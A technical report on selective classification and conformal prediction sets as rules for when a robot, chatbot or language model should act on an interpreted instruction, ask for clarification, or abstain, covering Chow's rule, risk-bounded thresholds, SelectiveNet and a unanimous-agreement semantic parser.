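# Selective Prediction and Conformal Prediction Sets as Rules for When to Act on an Interpreted Goal

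## Acting only where an answer can be trusted

Selective prediction and conformal prediction are machine learning methods for handling doubt about an answer. A selective predictor answers some inputs and declines the rest. A conformal predictor returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a probability the user chooses beforehand. C. K. Chow laid out a theory of when to reject an input in papers from 1957 and 1970, and conformal prediction dates from the late 1990s. Researchers typically used these methods for doubt about a fact, such as whether a patient has a disease. More recently, they have also applied them to doubt about what a person wants done.

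*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. The instruction could mean either bowl, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. If only the plastic bowl were there, the robot could act without asking. With both there, a short question takes the user a few seconds to answer and removes the danger. But a robot that questioned every instruction would be of little use, so it needs a rule for when to act and when to ask. Selective prediction and conformal prediction can both supply one.

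### Answering, abstaining and sets of labels

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For the robot, the input is the scene together with the instruction, and the labels might be "plastic bowl" and "metal bowl". Most classifiers also produce a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. A common choice is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label, but this is an estimate and can be badly off.

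A selective classifier adds a second part that decides whether to release the answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write it as a pair (f, g), where f picks the label and g(x) is 1 if the system answers on input x and 0 if it abstains. Two quantities describe how such a pair performs:

answer rate = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

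E is the average over inputs X and their correct labels Y, and ℓ is the loss, usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, answers 800 and gets 16 of those wrong. Its answer rate is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. Selective risk excludes the 200 inputs the system declined, so a low value means little without the answer rate.

Conformal methods leave the classifier's list of labels partly standing. For each input they return a prediction set C(X), the labels not yet ruled out. The property they aim at, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call marginal coverage, is

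P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where the user picks the error level α. With α = 0.05, the set contains the right label at least 95% of the time. That probability is the set coverage. A prediction set with exactly one label is a singleton, which *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, a paper on getting more of them, describes as often the most desirable outcome (*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025)).

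The guarantee holds for any underlying model, but a poor model reaches the chosen coverage only by producing large sets. The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that 95% is an average over all inputs. Coverage may be higher than 95% on easy inputs and much lower on some recognisable group of hard ones.

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee depends on a calibration set and an assumption called exchangeability. The calibration set consists of labelled examples kept out of training, which the method uses to set its threshold for excluding labels. Exchangeability means that the calibration examples and future examples could be shuffled without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed stock, even though they are not independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat exchangeability as the assumption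 that conformal prediction needs.

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions that produced the calibration data and the conditions of use. For example, a robot might be calibrated in kitchens with one bowl on the counter and then sent to a restaurant. After a shift, the procedure still runs and returns sets as before, but the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

The literature uses "coverage" in two senses. In work on rejection, it usually means the answer rate, as it does in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021). In conformal prediction, it means the probability that the set contains the right label. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses both senses. Raising one kind of coverage can lower the other. If a conformal predictor returned every label for every input, its set coverage would be 100%, but a robot that acted only on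 single-label sets would never act, so its answer rate would be zero.

From here on, "answer rate" means the share of inputs the system answers, and "set coverage" means the probability that the prediction set contains the right label. This report uses "coverage" alone only in "risk-coverage curve", the standard name for a plot of selective risk against answer rate as the threshold for answering varies. Smirnov (2023), in *Coverage vs Acceptance-Error Curves for Conformal Classification Models*, draws a similarly named curve that plots set coverage against the average share of wrong labels included in the sets. Some recent methods need both answer rate and set coverage. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which inputs to accept and another to determine the size of the prediction set for each accepted input, with a separate target for each threshold.

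### Three tests for acting

An agreement region is the set of inputs on which all the remaining candidates, whether models or readings of an instruction, recommend the same output. For example, a user's request might mean "the nearest bowl" or "the microwave-safe bowl". The two readings agree in every scene where the microwave-safe bowl is the nearest one. In those scenes the robot can act without settling which reading is right, which makes the idea attractive for an agent with an unclear goal. The three tests in common use each approximate the agreement region, some more closely than others.

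The oldest test asks whether one model's confidence exceeds a threshold. *Classification with Reject Option*, by Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), gives a version in which the system takes its largest estimated probability and abstains if that falls below a value t. A higher t means fewer answers and, if the estimates are reasonably good, fewer mistakes among them. The choice of t depends on what the user can specify. Franc and colleagues distinguish three cases: the user can set a penalty for each abstention, a ceiling on selective risk with the highest possible answer rate under it, or a floor on the answer rate with the lowest possible risk. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which is to answer when the expected loss on an input is below a cut-off and abstain when it is above. Applying the rule exactly requires the true probabilities, so in practice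 the confidence score is used instead. The inputs that pass form a region where the system can act, like an agreement region, but a single model's score sets the boundary, and another model that fits the data equally well may give different answers inside it.

Unanimity is a stricter test. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) have their system answer only when every model consistent with the training data gives the same output, and otherwise return "don't know". If the true rule is among the candidate models and the data contain no errors, the true rule is one of the consistent models, so any unanimous answer must match it.

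El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy with certain zero risk can have a higher answer rate than this one. They also noted that the best rule for deciding when to answer is not a threshold on soft scores, the usual heuristic. How often the system gets to answer depends on the number of candidates. With a finite class F of candidates and m training examples, the answer rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

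1 − (1/m) · (|F| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

(For a very small input space, the number of possible inputs can replace |F|.) Twenty candidates, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 give an answer rate of at least 98%. With an infinite class, the answer rate can be zero however many examples the system has seen. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed such a case with ordinary linear classifiers, where there are always two classifiers that fit the examples but disagree on the new input.

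Often no candidate fits the data perfectly, so requiring a perfect fit would leave no candidates to compare. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, keep every candidate whose training error is close to the lowest and answer only where all of them agree. With high probability, these answers match those of the best candidate in the class, but they may still be wrong because that candidate may be mistaken.

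The remaining test is to act when a conformal set has one member. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) points out that any conformal predictor becomes a selective classifier if every output other than a singleton counts as an abstention. The candidates are labels, and one model's scores eliminate all but one of them, so a singleton does not show agreement. In the simplest version, a label stays in the set if its score clears a cut-off taken from the calibration data. This can be more cautious than a confidence threshold. If the robot's model gives the plastic bowl 0.95 and the metal bowl 0.05, a threshold of 0.9 lets the robot act. A conformal cut-off of 0.02, which can result when the model was badly wrong on some calibration examples, leaves both bowls in the set, so the robot asks.

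Set coverage of 95% applies to all the sets together, but a user of the robot cares about the unaided error rate, which is the error rate on singletons, where the robot acts without help. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 sets are singletons and 50 of the 1,000 miss the right label. The unaided error rate would be 8.3% if all 50 misses were singletons and zero if none were. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used several incompatible formulas for this rate.

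They also separate two reasons for holding back, and an agent should probably respond to them differently. With two labels, a set containing both means that the method cannot tell them apart, which they call ambiguity rejection. An empty set means that neither label fits well, as happens with inputs unlike anything in the training data, and they call that novelty rejection. The robot should ask "which bowl?" after an ambiguity rejection, but that might be the wrong question after a novelty rejection.

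### Readings of an instruction as labels

Applying these methods to goals requires treating interpretation as classification, where the inputs are instructions or situations and the labels are either readings of the instruction or next actions. Instructions can be ambiguous in ordinary ways. *CATWAY* (2026), which tests robot decisions on written scenarios, uses five sources of ambiguity: several objects match the description, a parameter is missing and has no safe default, the destination is vague, the order or scope is unspecified, or the user has a preference that the robot has not learned.

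Customer service chatbots are the clearest example. Their designers already keep a list of intents, meaning the things a customer may want. In *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024) build a conformal set of intents for each message. If the set contains one intent, the chatbot proceeds. If it contains a few, the chatbot asks a question that names them. If it exceeds a limit, which den Hengst and colleagues advise setting no higher than seven, the chatbot asks the customer to rephrase or hands the conversation to a person. Their seven main datasets, one of them from a Dutch bank, have between 12 and 175 intents each.

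The customer may want something that is not on the fixed list, and then no set of listed intents contains the right one, at any confidence level. Den Hengst and colleagues treat an oversized set as a sign that this has happened. This is a reasonable heuristic, but it is not part of the guarantee.

Robots rarely come with a list of intents, so Ren and colleagues have a language model propose four possible next steps for each situation. The system adds a fifth option, meaning that none of the four is right, and the conformal method then prunes the five. They formally describe a scenario as an environment, an instruction and a goal, where the instruction only partly reveals the goal. The label is the correct next step. Because the labels are actions rather than readings of the instruction, the robot need not ask about two readings that call for the same step. However, more than one reading may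 still be possible when only one action remains, and those readings may call for different steps later.

All the cases raise the question of whether a guarantee about labels becomes a guarantee about doing what was meant. Ren and colleagues prove a version of this for a single step. If the set contains the correct option with a given probability, and a human who is asked always picks correctly from it, then the robot completes the task with at least that probability. The guarantee also requires that new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration scenarios, and that the person who labelled the calibration examples marked what users really wanted.

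Correct labels can be consistent with more than one goal. Suppose the plastic bowl happened to be the nearer one in every example. A robot that fetches the nearest bowl then gets every label right, and so does one that looks for a bowl safe to heat. Safe heating is the intended goal, the one the user wants. Nearness is a proxy goal, a different goal that recommends the same actions in all the examples seen so far. A model that has learned nearness can be highly confident and make no errors during calibration. Requiring all candidate goals to agree before acting would stop the robot at the first scene where the metal bowl is nearer, provided both goals are among the candidates.

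## Image classifiers that may decline to answer

Image classification is a simple setting for these rules because the user's goal is clear. Each picture has one correct label, but the classifier may not find it. Researchers developed much of the practice of abstention on image classifiers and now apply it to language models with few changes.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs c. Let p be the probability that the classifier's top label is correct. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − p, while abstaining costs c whatever the truth is. Answering is at least as cheap as abstaining when

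1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule. If c = 0.1, the classifier should answer only when p is at least 0.9. At p = 0.95, the expected loss from answering is 0.05, half the loss from abstaining. At p = 0.8, it is 0.2, twice the loss from abstaining. A user who chooses c = 0.1 is willing to accept ten abstentions to avoid one error.

The rule does not require the exact value of p. With c = 0.2, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it is enough to know that p is above 0.8. But an estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed using several thresholds related to the classes.

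Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) shows that the error rate can be calculated without labelled data if the probabilities are exact. Raising c slightly makes the classifier answer a few more inputs, and its top label is wrong on a fraction c of them. Adding up the errors from each small increase gives the total error rate. Real classifiers only estimate the probabilities, so the methods below count errors on labelled examples instead.

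Chow's rule has recently reappeared in proposals for testing language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. At exactly 90% confidence, the expected score for answering is therefore 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for "I don't know". This is Chow's rule with c = 0.1 on a different scale. *CATWAY* extends the same comparison of expected costs to a robot that can act, ask or refuse.

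### A risk-coverage curve from ten inputs

On a labelled sample, answer rate and selective risk are simple proportions. To draw a risk-coverage curve from them, sort the inputs from most to least confident, then lower the threshold past one input at a time. Here are ten invented inputs:

| Confidence of the last input answered | Its outcome | Answer rate | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
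| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.91 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.84 | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 0.76 | right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 0.67 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 0.51 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The curve plots the last column against the third. It rises with each error and falls with each correct answer, so answering less often does not always lower the risk.

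The best point on the curve depends on what the user specifies. If each abstention carries a penalty of 0.1, answering only the top three inputs gives the lowest total penalty, 0.7, with seven abstentions and no errors. If the user caps selective risk at 15%, the highest possible answer rate is 70%. If the user requires an answer rate of at least 80%, the lowest possible selective risk is 22.2%, which the classifier reaches by answering 90% of inputs.

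With Chow's threshold of 0.9, the classifier would have answered five inputs, for a total loss of 1.5. If the confidences were true probabilities, those five answers would contain 0.26 errors on average, but they contained one. Ten inputs are too few to tell whether the confidences are inaccurate or the sample was unlucky.

A cap on selective risk applies to the average, so the classifier may answer inputs that are individually riskier than the cap. The input with confidence 0.76 has an estimated 24% chance of error, but the inputs with higher confidence keep the average under 15%. Franc and colleagues derive the exact cut-off for this problem. They also show that a confidence score can support the best rule as long as it ranks the inputs correctly by expected loss, even if the scores are not accurate probabilities.

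### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

A threshold that works well on a sample may do worse on new inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to account for this with a trained network. They chose to cap the error rate because it is often hard to say how much worse an error is than declining to answer. For example, it is unclear how many needless handovers from an autopilot to the driver are as bad as one mistake.

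The user picks a target risk r\* and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, then uses m fresh labelled examples to find a threshold:

1. Rank the examples by the network's confidence in its answers.
2. Use the confidence of the middle example as a trial threshold. Count the n examples at or above it, and the k errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk at that threshold.
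4. If b is below r\*, move to a lower threshold, halfway through the range still in play. Otherwise move to a higher one in the same way.
5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, return the last threshold together with its bound.

The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of errors in n independent answers. It is the value of b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

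The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. If the true rate were any higher than b, seeing so few errors would be very unlikely.

Small samples give weak bounds. In the table above, the top three answers are all correct, but with δ = 0.05 they guarantee only that the error rate is below 77%. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.001, a threshold that lets through 500 answers without an error guarantees an error rate below about 1.8%.

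The algorithm divides δ by the number of rounds because each threshold it tries is another chance for the error rate to look low by luck. It halves the range each round, so 25,000 examples need only 15 rounds. On a curve that rises and falls, like the one in the table, this search can miss a threshold that would allow more answers. The bound it returns still holds, since the proof covers every threshold tried, but Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the bound can be far from r\* if the confidence score is badly skewed. The user should therefore check the bound as well as the target.

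Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores. One was the network's largest output probability. The other, MC-dropout, runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. The largest output probability worked better on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the network answered for 60% of the images, its single best guess had a 10% error rate with this score, compared with more than 20% with MC-dropout.

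Their best-known result is a guarantee of at most 2% error on ImageNet with 99.9% confidence. This confidence level means that at most one in a thousand sets of examples used to choose the threshold would produce a false bound. Under this guarantee, the network ResNet-50 answered 59% of about 25,000 test images and got 1.9% of its answers wrong. VGG-16, an older design, answered 54%.

These figures are for the "top-5" task, where an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. When only the best guess counted, ResNet-50 answered just 26% of the images under the same 2% guarantee. This figure is more relevant to an agent that has to commit to one action.

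### Training the network to abstain

Selection with Guaranteed Risk leaves the network unchanged. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) tried to improve on this by training the classifier and its abstention rule together. They compare joint training to studying for an exam with ten questions, one per topic, of which students must answer five. A student who knows this in advance can study only the five easiest topics.

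SelectiveNet is one network with three outputs. The prediction head f names the label, and the selection head g produces a number between 0 and 1, with the system answering if that number is above 0.5. An auxiliary head h also predicts the label, but only during training. If a is the answer rate the user wants, training minimises

α · [selective risk + λ · max(0, a − answer rate)²] + (1 − α) · (average loss of h)

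The squared term penalises the network for answering too few inputs, since otherwise it could lower its selective risk by answering almost nothing. The auxiliary head must make a prediction for every training image. Without it, the network would focus on a fraction of the images, possibly the wrong ones, before it had learned useful visual features. Geifman and El-Yaniv set α to 0.5 and λ to 32.

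The answer rate still missed its target on test images. A network trained to answer 75% of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, answered 80%. Adjusting the cut-off on g fixes this and needs only unlabelled images. After adjustment, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86% at an 80% answer rate, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network with a confidence threshold. At a 70% answer rate, the error rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. On a set of house-number images, the two did not clearly differ at a 95% answer rate.

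Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, concluded that these gains came from the better classifier that the shared training produced, rather than from a better choice of when to abstain. When they kept classifiers trained by such methods but used the classification scores to decide when to abstain, the results improved.

### Language models in 2026

The image networks in those experiments are long out of date, but the procedure for choosing a threshold is still useful. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply a similar procedure to question answering. For each question, they sample ten answers from the model and measure how much the meanings differ, using a score called semantic entropy. They then compute an upper bound on the error rate for each of K fixed thresholds,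 allowing each bound a failure probability of δ/K. Among the thresholds whose bound is below the target error rate, the system uses the one that permits the most answers. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target cannot be met.

That happened often when the target was strict. Dong and Shinnou tested seven fairly small open models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, splitting the data into calibration and test halves 100 times. With a 5% error target and the binomial bound, Qwen2.5-14B answered 62% of the questions and got 4.0% of those wrong, compared with 8.8% if it had answered all of them. The procedure found no acceptable threshold for Vicuna-7B in 99 of the 100 splits. A looser bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, failed in every split for six of the seven models.

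The experiments do not quite match the theorem. The algorithm in the experiments tries every score in the calibration set and uses δ where the proof uses δ/K. Dong and Shinnou justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, which tries thresholds in a set order without dividing δ, but that method has to stop at the first failure and their algorithm does not. The guarantee also covers cases where the system finds no threshold, so it does not ensure that most of the thresholds it does find are safe. On a set of commonsense questions, Vicuna-13B passed the 5% test in only 14 splits, and its error rate in those averaged 5.5%.

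*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses the same kind of binomial bound to decide which answers to mathematics problems to accept. Its guarantee covers the whole process, including translating each problem into a formal language and searching for a proof.

Another approach controls the error rate averaged over possible calibration samples, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound that holds for nearly every sample. Bumps in the risk-coverage curve are a problem for this approach. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that standard conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction to other kinds of error, can fail arbitrarily badly when the loss does not consistently rise or fall as the threshold increases. His remedy depends on stability, which is how much the risk changes when one example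 is added to or removed from the calibration set.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, found an exact case of such a failure in Linear Expectation Constraints, a method several of them had published earlier that year. With 25 calibration examples and a 20% target, the method's true average error rate was 20.8%. This small excess occurs even when all the examples are independent draws from one source.

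The repaired method starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and loosens it only by a limited number of examples, which makes it more cautious. On the commonsense questions, with a 20% error target, Qwen2.5-32B answered 78% and got 7.8% of those wrong. With the earlier method, it answered nearly everything and got 16% wrong, which was also within the target.

Other researchers train the language model itself to say when it does not know. Such models are hard to compare because they answer different shares of the questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

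They therefore compare methods at the same answer rate a, and split the selective risk into parts:

selective risk = r₀/a − G_ans − ((1 − a)/a) · G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of errors that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions on questions the original model would have got wrong.

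Suppose a model would get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all, but it abstains on 200, including 170 it would have gotten wrong. It then makes 130 errors in 800 answers, an error rate of 16.25%. If training also corrects a net 40 of those answers, the rate falls to 11.25%, even though the model is no better at choosing when to abstain.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining. On average, 84.3% of its abstentions fell on questions the original model would have got wrong. A semantic entropy threshold on the untrained model did just as well, at 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its risk by about 5 percentage points. Feng and colleagues had found a similar pattern with image classifiers.

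If so, training a model only for accuracy and adding a threshold afterwards should work. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. At the same answer rates, this method's error rate averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, though TruthRL did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons. Users can also move the threshold later, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining hardly changed how often it answered. These results come from factual questions and models of about 8 billion parameters, so they may not carry over to larger models or to agents.

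Putting the threshold in the prompt would offer some of the same flexibility. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to adjust to a stated confidence target, after an earlier attempt produced much the same behaviour at every target. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used prompting alone. They asked models for a confidence score, gave them principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and told them they would receive rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when confidence is above 70%.

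GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions in one test, and 35.5% of its answers were wrong. If its confidence had been accurate and it had followed the payoffs, at most about 30% of its answers would have been wrong. Zong and colleagues also made the model guess on the questions it had declined to answer. It had abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right, so the abstentions were far from random.

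### When confidence misleads

A threshold is useful only if confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Language models' self-reported confidence can fail to meet this condition. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) tested models from four families and found that their self-reported confidence was highest when they fabricated answers. A random correct answer had only a 28–36% chance of receiving a higher score than a random fabricated one, where guessing would give 50%. With scores like these, raising the threshold tends to make the remaining answers worse. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that wrong answers usually came with somewhat lower confidence than right ones, but the averages were nearly identical for one DeepSeek setting.

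Scores computed from the model's output probabilities work better, ranking a right answer above a wrong one about 79–85% of the time in Wang and colleagues' experiments. However, Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, and that refitting the probe afterwards largely fixed this. A binomial bound remains valid even when the scores rank answers poorly, but the system may then be able to answer in very few cases.

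However, the bound does not hold under distribution shift. If a user of the ImageNet classifier switched to photographs from a different source, the network might remain just as confident while making many more errors, and those errors would pass the threshold. The data changed in a similar way for conformal classifiers calibrated before COVID-19 and used during it.

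## A question parser that answers only when all consistent models agree

The unanimity test can keep its guarantee when the inputs change, unlike a confidence threshold. Khani and colleagues used the test to build a parser that translates questions about geography into database queries.

### Consistent mappings and safe inputs

The parser treats a question as a bag of words, ignoring their order, and a query as a bag of predicates, which are the terms the database uses. A mapping M assigns each word some predicates, or none, and the output for a question is the sum of what its words contribute. Suppose there are three training examples:

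| Question | Predicates in the query |
|---|---|
| cities in Iowa | city, IA |
| cities in Ohio | city, OH |
| area of Iowa | area, IA |

The examples do not show which word produces which predicate. The predicate "city" could come from "cities" or from "in", and the predicate "area" could come from "area" or from "of". "Iowa" and "Ohio" can only mean IA and OH, so exactly four mappings fit.

For a family of mappings and training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), two sets define the parser's behaviour:

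C = {M in the family : M(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i}

F = {x : every M in C gives the same output M(x)}

C is the set of consistent mappings, and F is its agreement region, which Khani and colleagues call the safe inputs. The parser returns an answer for inputs in F and "don't know" for all others.

The question "area of Ohio" does not appear in the training data, but all four mappings turn it into {area, OH}, so the parser answers. The mappings give four different outputs for "area in Ohio": {area, OH}, {city, OH}, {area, city, OH} and {OH}. The parser therefore declines to answer, even though every word in the question appears in the training data.

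If the family contains the true mapping and the training examples have no errors, the true mapping is in C. The parser's answers are then provably right, so its precision, the share of answers that are right, is 100%.

The parser also has the highest recall possible under this guarantee, where recall is the share of all questions it answers correctly. Outside F, at least two consistent mappings give different outputs, and either could be the true one, so any answer would be wrong under at least one of them. Since this parser makes no errors, its recall equals its answer rate.

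The proof does not depend on how likely an input is, so the answers remain correct even if the training questions are few and unrepresentative or an adversary chooses them.

### Adding and subtracting questions

Because a mapping works word by word, adding or subtracting questions adds or subtracts their outputs. The parser can therefore derive "area of Ohio" from the three examples:

| | area | of | cities | in | Ohio | Iowa | Output |
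|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities in Ohio | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | city + OH |
| − cities in Iowa | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | − city − IA |
| + area of Iowa | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | area + IA |
| = area of Ohio | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | area + OH |

The training examples always contain "area" and "of" together, so the derivation does not determine which word produces the predicate "area". Khani and colleagues proved that if mappings may use any real numbers, including fractions and negative ones, the safe inputs are exactly those you can build from the training questions by scaling, adding and subtracting. For any other question, some change to the mapping alters the output for that question but leaves every training output the same. "Area in Ohio" is one of these questions because it contains "area" without "of".

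Real numbers also make the check fast. With whole numbers, the parser must solve two integer programs to decide whether one question is safe, which can be very slow. If the family allows real numbers, C is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two consistent mappings is also consistent. The parser then needs only two mappings from C. It finds M₁ in the interior of C and draws M₂ at random from a small ball around M₁. At test time, it answers a question only if M₁ and M₂ agree.

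Two mappings are enough because, if some members of C disagree about a question x, the mappings that match M₁'s output on x form a slice of C with fewer dimensions than C itself, like a line drawn across a disc. A point drawn at random from a disc has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line. So if M₂ matches M₁ on x, then with probability 1 all members of C agree on x.

Agreement between an arbitrary pair of mappings does not guarantee that all the mappings agree. Two of the four mappings above assign the predicate "city" to the word "cities", so they agree about the one-word question "cities", but the other two assign it no predicate.

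### Results on real questions

GeoQuery is a set of 880 questions about US geography, such as "what river runs through the most states", each paired with a query. Khani and colleagues trained their parser on 600 questions and tested it on the other 280. Because "largest" means longest in "largest river" and biggest in "largest city", they mapped pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. They also dropped training examples that did not fit with the rest.

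The parser recovered the right predicates for 70% of the test questions. Predicates can sometimes combine into more than one query, and the parser answered only if exactly one combination was compatible with the training data. It produced full queries for 59% of the questions, all of them correct. The best parser of the time had 91.1% precision and recall, so it answered more questions correctly, but users could not tell from its output which answers were wrong. Khani and colleagues suggest using their parser as a first pass and sending the questions it doesn't answer to people.

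The theorem does not explain the perfect score, because no mapping in the family describes real English exactly. The score is ordinary test evidence, based on about 165 correct answers and no errors. By the binomial bound used for image classifiers, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 1.8% on similar questions.

Khani and colleagues tested how the parser handled badly chosen training examples, using artificial data where the assumptions did hold. They compared it with a least-squares fit that abstained when its predicted counts were too far from whole numbers. They trained both on many random subsets of the data and picked out the worst subsets for each method. The unanimous parser kept 100% precision throughout, while the least-squares fit could fall below 100% at every threshold.

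The parser can also choose which questions to have labelled. It requests labels only for questions it can't already build from earlier ones, since the others would add no information. With this rule, it needed half as many labelled examples to reach the same recall.

Some training data give only the final answer, which can fit more than one query. For example, 44825 is both the area of Ohio in square miles and the zip code of Chatfield. Khani and colleagues' parser keeps both queries as candidates and answers a new question only when the choice between them doesn't change the answer. An agent that learns from outcomes has a similar problem when one outcome satisfies both the intended goal and a proxy goal.

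### The cost of each extra candidate

Learning theorists call the set of candidates that fit the training data the version space, a term from Tom Mitchell's 1977 work. El-Yaniv and Wiener call answering only where the whole version space agrees the "consistent selective strategy". They proved it optimal by constructing a case in which any rule that also answers elsewhere fails. Suppose such a rule answers an input x on which two consistent candidates, h₁ and h₂, disagree, and its answer matches h₁. Suppose also that h₂ is the truth and that x occurs with a small probability ε. The same training examples could still occur, the rule would still answer as h₁ does, and its error rate would be ε instead of zero.

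The strategy is simple to implement for linear classifiers. The system adds the new input to the training data with a positive label and checks whether a straight boundary can still separate the two classes. It then repeats the check with a negative label. If the classes can be separated both times, some classifiers that fit the training data label the input positive and others label it negative, so the system abstains.

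El-Yaniv and Wiener's lower bound on the answer rate falls linearly as the number of candidates grows. In ordinary learning, where the system answers everything and may make errors, the corresponding bound depends only on the logarithm of that number. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed answer rate is 98% for 20 candidates, 86% for 200, 30% for 1,000 and zero for 1,500. These are worst-case figures, though El-Yaniv and Wiener found a family of candidates that comes within a constant factor of them. For inputs drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the strategy's answer rate approaches 100% as examples accumulate, even when the candidates are infinitely many linear classifiers. Methods that can inspect unlabelled test inputs have other ways to avoid the worst case.

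When noisy labels leave no perfect fit, every candidate whose training error is close to the lowest gets a vote. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, calculated how close it must be for the vote to include the best candidate. Let f̂ be the candidate with the lowest training error and f\* the one with the lowest true error. Let σ be a limit, valid with high probability, on the gap between any candidate's training error and its true error. Then

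training error of f\* ≤ true error of f\* + σ ≤ true error of f̂ + σ ≤ training error of f̂ + 2σ

So f\* is among the candidates within 2σ of the lowest training error, and any unanimous answer matches the answer of f\*.

The margin 2σ can be very wide. For straight-line classifiers in a plane, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Wiener and El-Yaniv's formula gives a margin of about 0.32. If the best classifier had a training error of 5%, one with an error of 35% would still be among the classifiers that must agree. In practice, Wiener and El-Yaniv used an approximation. It trains one model that must label the new input positive and another that must label it negative, and abstains if the two fit the training data about equally well. On medical data sets, this worked better than the usual method of abstaining near the decision boundary.

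### Knows what it knows

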